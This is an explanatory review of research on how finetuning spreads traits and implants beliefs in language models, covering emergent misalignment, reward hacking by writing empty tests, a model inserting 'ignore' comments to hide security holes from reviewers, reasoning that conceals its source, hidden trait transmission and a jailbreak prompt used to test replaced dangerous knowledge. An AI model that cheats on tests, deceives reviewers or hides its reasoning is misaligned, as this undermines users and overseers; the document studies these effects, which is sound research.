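In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used no descriptions. They trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained random errors. No single document identifies the place, but three distances are usually enough to locate it. When asked for the place's real name, the model was right 56% of the time. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighboring countries, although its training documents contained nothing about food.

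The model probably worked out the locations during training, not when it answered. When the researchers put up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed. Trained models could also combine weak evidence from many examples. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell from GPT-3.5's probabilities which of the two coins it had been trained on.

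GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. But performance was poor on more complicated problems, such as identifying two unnamed functions from a mixture of their outputs. They concluded that models of that time were unlikely to make dangerous inferences this way.

Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews evidence that a model trained to display some behavior can then describe that behavior, even though no training document describes it. The paper suggests that models learn to favor reliable sources in a similar way, by inferring that a hidden cause, the source's reliability, explains the examples.

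More pretraining doesn't make generalization steadily more reliable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model OLMo3, saved at different points in pretraining, on data about unnamed cities and functions. The ability to identify them appeared and disappeared between neighboring versions. In a simpler arithmetic test, accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens of pretraining, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The researchers suspect that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent data determines which prevails.

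### From a few reactions to a belief

People rarely state their deepest assumptions about themselves, but their reactions often reveal them. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on such reactions acquires those assumptions. They used six beliefs from the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy: that one is worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, almost never naming the belief. They then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set of reactions at a time.

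The main test had 60 questions on topics the training prompts hadn't asked about, such as how someone copes with or explains a setback. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief, so the average share for a belief before training was 16.7%. Training raised the trained belief's share by 14 to 24 percentage points in every model. A general shift in mood can't fully explain this increase. When models chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as their training, that reply expressed the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

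The belief also affected unrelated tasks. When they couldn't say "I don't know", the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered about the same number of factual questions correctly. When they could, the incapable version said it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one on questions that both could answer.

The "I don't know" result is better evidence of a belief than the questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the questionnaire shift came from the model rating certain replies as more likely regardless of the situation. Correcting for this reduced the shift from 22 points to 6, and what remained was not specific to the trained belief. The researchers' theory also failed in places. For example, training on "unlovable" reactions had no clear effect on behavior.

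### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training on a narrow topic can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Betley, Cocola and colleagues call this *weird generalization* in a December 2025 paper. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the abstract. They trained a model to give outdated names for bird species, and on topics unrelated to birds it then behaved as if it were the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A small set of bird names gave a modern model an old outlook, whereas Levine and colleagues had to keep modern text out of talkie's training data to achieve this.

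The same team trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, a robot that protects people in the second film of its series. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of the first film's Terminator. The refund assistant's behaviour reversed because it applied the same rule to different customers, whereas here the goals themselves reversed. The training examples were all benevolent, so the model must have drawn the malevolent goals from what it already knew about the films.

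The open model Qwen3-14B generalized in a similar way in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), where training on place names alone led it to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history.

In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models trained only to write insecure code claimed, for example, that humans should be enslaved. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or on examples of cheating on harmless tasks.

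*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured misalignment from finetuning with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Most studies use a small set of questions and a single score. The team tested eight models, each finetuned separately on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, and found that models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in very different ways. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so the cause was the content of the answers rather than finetuning itself.

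The same training can even have opposite effects on different versions of a model. Wen and colleagues trained many saved versions of OLMo3 on the same insecure code, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer.

### Giving the model a reason

Developers can limit this spread by giving the model a reason for the bad behavior during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as malicious. When the prompt was removed after training, the models very rarely showed broad misalignment. This is probably because bad code is unsurprising from a malicious assistant, so training on it changes the model's general behavior less.

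But the models had still learned the trait. Telling them that they were evil easily brought it back, and telling them that they wrote insecure code, or even *secure* code, brought it back to some degree. A developer could therefore trigger the behavior while asking for the opposite. Domingues and colleagues note that some other remedies also hide emergent misalignment without removing it, so a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

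### A fact or a character?

The model may produce these results by learning a fact about the world and acting on it, or by selecting a *persona*, a character it can represent and act out. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out the second explanation in February 2026 as the *persona selection model*. In their account, a model learns to represent many characters in pretraining, and later training makes it more likely to act as some of them.

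The bird result illustrates how selection could work. Suppose that before finetuning, a model gives a 1% chance that the speaker is from the 19th century and a 0.01% chance that the speaker is a modern person whose only oddity is using antique names for birds. The bird data rule out an ordinary modern speaker but fit these two equally well. Their ratio therefore stays at 100 to 1, and the model now sounds like a 19th-century speaker about 99% of the time.

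But the same calculation works for facts. "The year is 1850" could replace the first speaker, and "it is the present, but birds have their old names" could replace the second. Berglund and colleagues' experiment is also ambiguous, because in it the model learned a fact about a character.

The two explanations make different predictions about who is affected. If a model has learned a general fact, it should use that fact whoever is speaking, and it shouldn't matter much whose words it learned from. If it has selected a persona, the change should mostly affect its own character. Wu and colleagues tested this by presenting the same reactions in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet, so the speaker, or at least the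 format, did matter. But within each version, the model's judgments about itself, Sam and a stranger named Jordan changed by similar amounts. The models kept 44% to 88% of the shift when they no longer had the role they had trained in. Neither explanation predicts this whole pattern.

If training selects humanlike characters, traits that go together in people should also rise together in models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used finetuning to raise 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured how the other traits changed. Predictions from human personality research correlated with these side effects at 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The traits also formed the same three clusters in every model, which again suggests that training selects something like characters.

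Some side effects made less sense. Finetuning a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and finetuning it to claim sentience increased its tendency toward self-preservation. The side effects of finetuning on examples correlated only moderately (0.42) with those of reinforcement learning, and the persona selection model doesn't explain why the method should matter. Whatever the trait, finetuning also tended to move one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, back toward its base model, as if it were undoing some of the earlier post-training. Hunter and colleagues call persona selection "directionally correct" but far from a full account.

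Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model becomes a generally evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After training, the model's answers were less evil on questions further from the data, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead told models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that activity before finetuning could predict how misaligned particular answers would become.

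The format of the training data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. If the model had learned a character defined by its bad intentions, format should have mattered less.

This is good evidence against a complete switch to one evil persona, but it is consistent with a weaker version of the persona account. A model could represent a mixture of characters, with the bad one more likely to shape its answers in contexts that resemble its training. The figure of −0.73 may also overstate how predictable a single answer is, since it is based on averaged scores for groups of up to 20 questions.

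Neither explanation easily covers a result from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). A model became misaligned after training on number sequences generated by another misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The remaining numbers contained no facts about the world, and a reader could not tell from them what sort of character wrote them.

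### When a lesson stays narrow

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the persona account to explain why some lessons spread and others don't. It proposes that a model has a *default persona*, which is how it acts without special instructions, and *local personas* that particular prompts bring out. Training in a context close to the default changes the default itself, and the lesson spreads because the default influences the local personas. Training in a distant context mainly changes a local persona, so the lesson stays there.

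To test this, the team defined narrowness as

Δ = B_train − B_other

where B_train is how often a behavior appears under the prompt used in training, and B_other is its average rate under other prompts, leaving out any that ask for it. One of the behaviors was mentioning goblins, which is based on a real incident. OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about creatures in a nerdy persona, and goblins then turned up in its chatbot's other conversations. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so Δ was only 16.6 points.

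The team trained 120 models, covering four behaviors, 15 training prompts and two starting models. Before finetuning, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with its default prompt. The larger this difference, the more narrowly the trained behavior tended to generalize, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Reward hacking learned under one prompt spread further when the model's behaviour under that prompt was closer to its default. Researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating) under the same prompt. The model went on to cheat about as often under other prompts. Without the first step, it cheated 18.5 points more often under the "playful mentor" prompt than under others.

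The theory also suggests that penalizing any change in the model's default answers during training would keep a lesson from spreading to other prompts. This penalty cut goblin mentions under those prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. It also worked in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the model could pass by writing an empty test for its own program. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, and in 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in 0.2% or less and kept most of its gains in accuracy. With inoculation prompting, it cheated in 23% to 45%.

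The theory explains inoculation prompting fairly well. An instruction to be malicious is presumably far from the default persona, so the bad behaviour stays tied to that instruction and returns under similar ones. But both starting models were small, and the measure of distance compares activity under prompts that could differ in much more than character. Li and colleagues also found that what a model learns spreads less to contexts that are further from the training context inside the model, but they took this as evidence against the persona explanation. The two teams still disagree about whether the distance is between characters or just between texts.

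### Learning the wrong goal

A disposition can also reverse without a false fact or a change of character. In *goal misgeneralization*, a model learns a goal that matched the intended one throughout training, then pursues it competently when the two conflict. The refund assistant's developers want it to pay people who are owed money. Since every customer in its corpus is honest, a goal of getting customers what they ask for would have produced nearly the same actions. With a real thief, an assistant with that goal might approve a false claim and even help the thief fix the paperwork.

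The Pangolin models that kept writing in German come close to this. Their reward was the same whether they learned to "answer as Pangolin would" or to "answer in German", and they followed the second rule when the prompt named another chatbot. That could be a simple habit, though, because the experiment never required them to pursue a goal by new means.

Habits can be very specific. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a chat model, Tülu 3, that rejected true claims about inventions when a question followed a style common in its training data. It did so less often when other text came before the question, even when that text was ten examples of the model rejecting claims. A model with the goal of correcting its users should have kept rejecting claims after such examples, so Tülu 3 was probably responding to a superficial cue.

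Developers could try to tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Change in the test | Learned fact | Selected persona | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt corrects the fact | The behavior stops | The behavior continues | The behavior continues |
| The prompt assigns another character | The behavior continues | The behavior weakens or stops | The behavior continues |
| The test covers the character's other traits | They stay the same | They change too | They change only if that serves the goal |
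| Something blocks the usual action | The model has no reason to persist | The model reacts as the character would | The model looks for another way |

If the refund assistant becomes careful after a reminder that some customers lie, the problem was a false belief. If it takes the reminder into account and still looks for a way to pay the thief, a wrong goal is more likely. Real models may be harder to diagnose, because finetuning can change a model in several of these ways at once. For example, the cheating that continued under an explicit ban could come from either a wrong goal or an altered default persona.

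None of these accounts yet gives precise forecasts. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the side effects of finetuning. Its forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the theory they told it to use, and it did about as well with no theory as with the best one. The side effects of the same training in other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. For now, developers who want to know how a trait will spread would do better to try the training on another model than to rely on a theory.

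## Do models come to believe the facts of an invented world?

A lesson's effects are easier to predict when the lesson is a single false claim, because anyone can work out what should follow from it. If the right temperature for a cake were 450°F, bakeries would need different recipes, ovens and safety rules. Researchers have therefore used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to teach models false claims one at a time, then checked how many of the consequences the models accept. Models absorb plausible claims surprisingly well. Claims that contradict basic knowledge can also change a model's behavior, but the model often rejects them when led to consider whether they are true.

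### From a description to a trained model

Wang and colleagues begin with a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world where the false claim is true. In the cake example, bakers in that world preheat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. The description also covers reasons and consequences, because the claim alone leaves too many details undecided. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, the documents would have to agree on whether a year was still the same length.

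A language model then reduces the description to a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists the kinds of documents that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks, and generates several specific ideas for each kind. It writes many documents for each idea, then critiques and revises them. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model had written its drafts without access to the description, so some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

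Slocum and colleagues usually generated 40,000 documents for a claim, which came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80. Each document began with a short tag. They trained the model on these documents mixed with web pages, but didn't train it to predict the tags. Without the tags and the web pages, the model brought up the false claim too often when answering unrelated questions.

The test questions often don't mention the claim. For the cake example, the team asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in a bakery kitchen, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Answering the last question takes several steps, because maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the invented world or the real one.

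A model can come to believe documents that don't look real. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly helped a great deal, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. The source did matter in an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, where GPT-3 favored the more reliable of two invented news outlets, but there other documents had confirmed which outlet was usually right. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the model had only the institutions' names to go on.

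The variety of the documents mattered more, but only for some questions. The team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to use the claim in a task or in reasoning about something else.

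### Which claims take hold

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of false claims. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were about earlier events. One of these was that twelve nations were bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The rest were egregiously false, such as the cake instructions, the inverse cube law and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

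Training made models more likely to accept all three kinds of false claim. In the strictest test, the model saw descriptions of both the true and false versions and reasoned about which was more likely. On this test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. The high scores for recent events are partly misleading, because the real events were surprising and models often judged the false versions more likely even without this training.

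Larger models were no harder to convince. The team trained three Claude models of increasing capability on the egregious claims, and overall belief stayed roughly constant. Belief also stayed flat or rose across OpenAI's GPT models and across a set of models that differed only in size. However, the most capable Claude model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

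Slocum and colleagues found that training on more documents strengthened belief in every model they tried. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The least plausible claims needed more documents and more varied ones. One such claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when the team used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 but kept the length of training the same.

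The probability a model gives a false claim before training predicts fairly well how strongly it will believe the claim afterwards. Across 24 claims, Slocum and colleagues found that the model's initial probability of choosing the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most of their measures of belief. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief much less well.

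### Three tests of belief depth

A model that answers "450°F" may only be repeating its training documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure *belief depth*, or how far a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like genuine knowledge.

They implanted the 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B using SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the team used the one that worked best. AlphaEdit changes the model's weights directly, so that a phrase like "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

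| Test | SDF | Prompting | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Rarely |
| Keeps the claim under challenge | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Often gives it up | Rarely |
| Represents the claim like a true statement | Usually, on an ordinary test | Usually, on an ordinary test | Rarely |
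| Escapes a test designed to catch implanted claims | Only for the most plausible claims | Rarely | Rarely |

AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others. It works on single sentences, so the team had to break each description into separate statements, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

Prompted and SDF models differed most when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief greatly in prompted models but only slightly in SDF models. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns, and the SDF models often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

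Thinking for longer also had a negligible effect on whether the models believed the false claims. The team implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F.

Wang and colleagues found similar persistence when they replaced a model's dangerous knowledge with false versions. When they used a long prompt to break down its refusals and asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the model recommended orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. This is good evidence that the false version had taken priority, but the true one could still be in the weights.

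### What the model represents internally

To see how a model represents a claim, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues first trained one on ordinary true and false statements. It classified most claims implanted by SDF as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. It did the same for most claims introduced by prompting, even though models readily gave those up, so this probe doesn't distinguish a firm belief from a temporary assumption.

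In a harder version of the test, the team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed the ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

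A difference in representation doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims. The team found that the probe relied on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up on their style. The 20 implanted true claims partly control for this, since they also came from synthetic documents, but writers have less reason to sound surprised by a true claim.

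Training can also affect the whole model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A model could therefore behave as if it fully believed a claim while its internal activity still contained evidence that it had been trained on that claim.

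### Why basic knowledge is hard to overwrite

A model's belief in a claim that contradicts basic knowledge is probably brittle, because so much else depends on that knowledge. The claim that the World Cup had twelve bidders would conflict with some news reports and little else. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with almost everything a model has read about planets, tides and satellites, since planets couldn't keep stable orbits under it. Documents about the invented world can explain away only a few of these conflicts, because nobody could list them all.

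This would also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law in physics problems but rejected it when given descriptions of both laws. An ordinary problem requires only a formula, and the model uses the one from its most recent training. Comparing the two laws also draws on the rest of what it learned about gravity, nearly all of which supports the true law. Neither team tested this explanation directly, though it fits the finding that the model's probabilities before training on a claim predict how well the training instills it.

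### Do neighboring beliefs change too?

A model that adopted a claim as people ideally do would also adjust related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. Slocum and colleagues found that some changes extended to distantly related beliefs. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

Results from probes of smaller Llama models are more mixed. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training on the cake documents raised the average probability of related statements from 0.48 to 0.75. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of the cake claim itself rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but related statements stayed at about 0.46. Training on the false claim about mathematics affected related statements in both models. The probabilities of unrelated statements also changed more in the smaller model, so some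 of its apparent consistency may have come from a general shift in probabilities.

After training on false material, the 8-billion-parameter model also distinguished less sharply between plain truths and plain falsehoods. The average gap in probability between true statements like "The Great Wall of China is in China" and false ones like "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games" shrank from 0.88 to about 0.73. Training on ordinary dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so the change may be due as much to unfamiliar material as to falsehood. It may also be related to reality drift, in which a model starts to treat unrelated made-up things as real.

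Attitudes seem to spread less than facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) used SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' sentiment changed on direct questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training models on liberal or conservative conversations instead did affect a practical task, a test of gender bias. One possible reason the SDF results differ from Slocum and colleagues' is that a recipe has to include an oven temperature, whereas few tasks require an opinion about factory farming.

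But models also fail to use implanted facts that are clearly relevant. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe this as one of the biggest problems in their work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Their models could recall a claim when asked but often ignored it in a task. In their example, a model that has read that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when rewriting a program, unless the documents had specifically discussed rewriting that kind of program.

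Models used the claims more when the researchers left out the tag and the web pages and wrote documents closer to the task. Putting the test prompts at the start of the training documents worked best, though it damaged some models' ability to chat. These changes make the claim more useful in an experiment but weaken the evidence that the model believes it. A model that needs separate documents for each situation may have learned a set of habits instead of one fact it can apply anywhere.

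### One model that accepts any fact

SDF requires a new training run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever its prompt presented as fact. They had Claude generate roughly 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects, along with documents that took each one for granted. During training, the fact appeared in a marked section of the prompt, and the model learned to predict a document about it. They then put new facts in that section and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

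In one test, the prompt stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model reasoned that it remembered this date, assumed the current year was 2023 and answered 28. The researchers wanted this kind of answer. An untrained model often accepts a fact in its prompt too, but usually mentions where the fact came from.

On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, which could hardly teach the model much about the subjects of the unseen facts. This suggests the model was mainly learning how to treat the marked section.

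The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the team also tested 50 false claims from two public datasets, with weaker results. Counting only answers that didn't cite the prompt, belief in the public claims rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000, while belief in the team's own unseen facts rose from about 0.54 to about 0.76.

When users pushed back, the model also gave up false claims more often than models trained by ordinary SDF on documents about the particular claim, but less often than a model with only a prompt. In this test, a user asked the model to reconsider and then told it that authoritative sources stated the opposite.

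Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This training matched SDF on some tests. But the reward covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more firmly.

They therefore also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. This is some evidence that the trained model doesn't secretly disbelieve the facts, though prompted claims had also passed Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe.

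The result was less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It had mostly learned to follow the marked section as an instruction. If more capable models are better at tracking where a claim came from, this method may work less well on them.

### Documents or questions and answers?

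Some evidence suggests that documents are a poor way to teach facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 finetuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models and found that question-and-answer pairs were among the best formats and encyclopedia-style articles among the worst. In one experiment, they trained a model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events in 2024, after its knowledge cutoff. The model then answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly. One question was about the heat index recorded in a Philippine town on a particular day.

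That was much harder than learning to bake at 450°F. The model had to learn hundreds of details, and many were numbers, which the study found harder to teach than other facts. Most of the study's experiments used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues used 20 million for a single claim and its supporting details. An SDF corpus also presents the claim in thousands of different ways, while a Wikipedia article may mention a heat index only once.

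Other experiments suggest that variety matters more than format. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned less from structured lists of invented facts than from varied documents about the same facts, even though the lists stated them more plainly. Slocum and colleagues found that invented conversations worked as well as documents if the model learned to predict both sides, but less well if it learned to predict only the assistant's replies.

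Question-and-answer pairs seem to work better when there is little data and users will ask direct questions. They are less suited to teaching a model to use a fact in its work. Sutradhar and Roger added short questions and answers to their training data, but this didn't raise the belief rate, because the model didn't carry the facts over into other tasks. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab also found that models were generally poor at using new facts in multi-step reasoning, even when they could state those facts on request.

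### Is this belief or only consistent behavior?

Claude 3.5 Haiku did not simply believe or disbelieve the inverse cube law under Wang and colleagues' loose definition of belief, which requires consistent behavior across many contexts.

In another experiment, they trained a model on the claim that reviewers skip code marked with an "ignore" comment, then told it to hide security holes in users' code. The model sometimes added such comments. Yet when it saw true and false versions of the claim side by side, it almost always recognized the one it was trained on as false. A model can evidently act on a claim that it would reject if asked to think it through.

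*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) proposes another way to test a belief, by seeing how it affects later learning. Learning to cheat on programming tests can cause emergent misalignment, apparently because models associate cheating with bad character. If a model really believed that such cheating was acceptable, learning to do it shouldn't have this effect. Telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting, does prevent the misalignment, so believing it might too.

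The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. The model passed behavioral tests of belief depth adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It defended the idea in debate and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time.

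The model that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that hadn't. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combination of ten measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The belief changed what the model said about cheating but didn't break the link between cheating and bad character. The documents may even have strengthened that link, because the model already behaved worse on one of the measures before it learned to cheat. Leaving out that measure didn't change the main result.

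SDF did influence later learning when the model had no strong association to overcome. In a second experiment, the documents described models that cheat as preferring *consequentialist* answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. After learning to cheat, the model gave such answers much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, though they tested only one model and one training environment. Their claim was also about whether something is acceptable, and a model might learn a false oven temperature more thoroughly than a new moral attitude.

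Their experiment gives a practical reason to care whether belief is more than consistent behavior. Two models that give the same answers now could still learn different things from the same training later. Ordinary tests of belief would not detect that difference, and a definition based only on current behavior would not capture it.

Long use in the real world may also reveal differences that short tests miss. A model running a bakery's ordering system would keep seeing recipes that list 350°F, and Wang and colleagues warn that such an agent might gradually correct its false belief. They hadn't tested this thoroughly, and Slocum and colleagues' debates lasted only four turns.

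## Can a model learn from fiction without taking it for fact?

Training on tens of thousands of documents about baking at 450°F can make a language model treat that as the right temperature. Models have surely been trained on even more text about Hogwarts, the school for wizards in the Harry Potter books, yet they treat it as invented. In a test by Nutter and colleagues, the open chat model Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. So a model can learn a great deal about an invented world without taking it for fact. Developers would like to get this result on purpose, because some of the most useful training material is fictional or shows behavior they don't want a model to copy.

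### Clues to what is real

Ordinary text contains many clues that Hogwarts is invented. Novels don't read like news reports, reviewers criticize the author's plots, encyclopedias call the school fictional, and newspapers don't cover it as they cover real schools. A model that took Hogwarts for a real school would predict the reviews, encyclopedias and newspapers badly, so pretraining probably teaches it to distinguish fiction from fact.

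Synthetic documents usually offer no such clues. They imitate news articles, textbooks and forum posts, they agree with one another, and nothing else in the corpus indicates that they are made up. If their claims are plausible, a model can learn them as fact and still predict the rest of the corpus about as well as before.

This explanation requires a model to learn which kinds of text to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that models can do this, at least in a toy setting. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers that used only the aliases. Other documents stated whom each alias stood for. Each began with one of two random strings, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and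 the other only for statements that didn't.

The team then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with both strings but without any questions. When tested, the model answered questions more accurately about the people introduced by the reliable string. The strings had no meaning at the start, so the model must have learned from the earlier training how much to rely on each.

The effect was small, first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and was stronger in larger models. When statements with the reliable string were correct for 95% of the aliases, the model still absorbed the few false ones more than true statements with the unreliable string. A model might likewise absorb a false report more if it looks like news. Slocum and colleagues found that citing respected institutions made no difference, though, so any such cue is probably subtler than a famous name.

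Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One involves the *gradient*, the set of small changes to a model's weights that would help it predict the current text. Early training may arrange the weights so that learning a statement from the reliable source also improves the answers that depend on it. The team found some support for this in the gradients for reliable-looking statements, which were more similar to the gradients for the matching answers even before the model had trained on either.

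A source's apparent reliability seems to affect what the model learns from a text. The other explanation is that the model stores statements from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. This is unlikely because, with the standard word order, a probe couldn't identify from the model's internal activity which string had introduced an alias.

### Labels have almost no effect

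Labeling the documents as fiction is an obvious way to supply the missing clue. Slocum and colleagues had noticed that disclaimers did little to prevent belief. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, measured the effect of disclaimers in Qwen3-8B, using about 10,000 documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. The documents include forum threads about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. In the labeled version, strongly worded notices before and after each document state that none of it happened.

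A similar set of documents described an invented dentist in Portland. There were also two collections of short texts, one about 24 invented novelists and one about 50 invented subjects from different fields. The model trained on each subject separately. The test questions carried no label. An answer counted as resisting the claim if it coherently treated the material as false, while making up opening hours for the dentist counted as believing in him.

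| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
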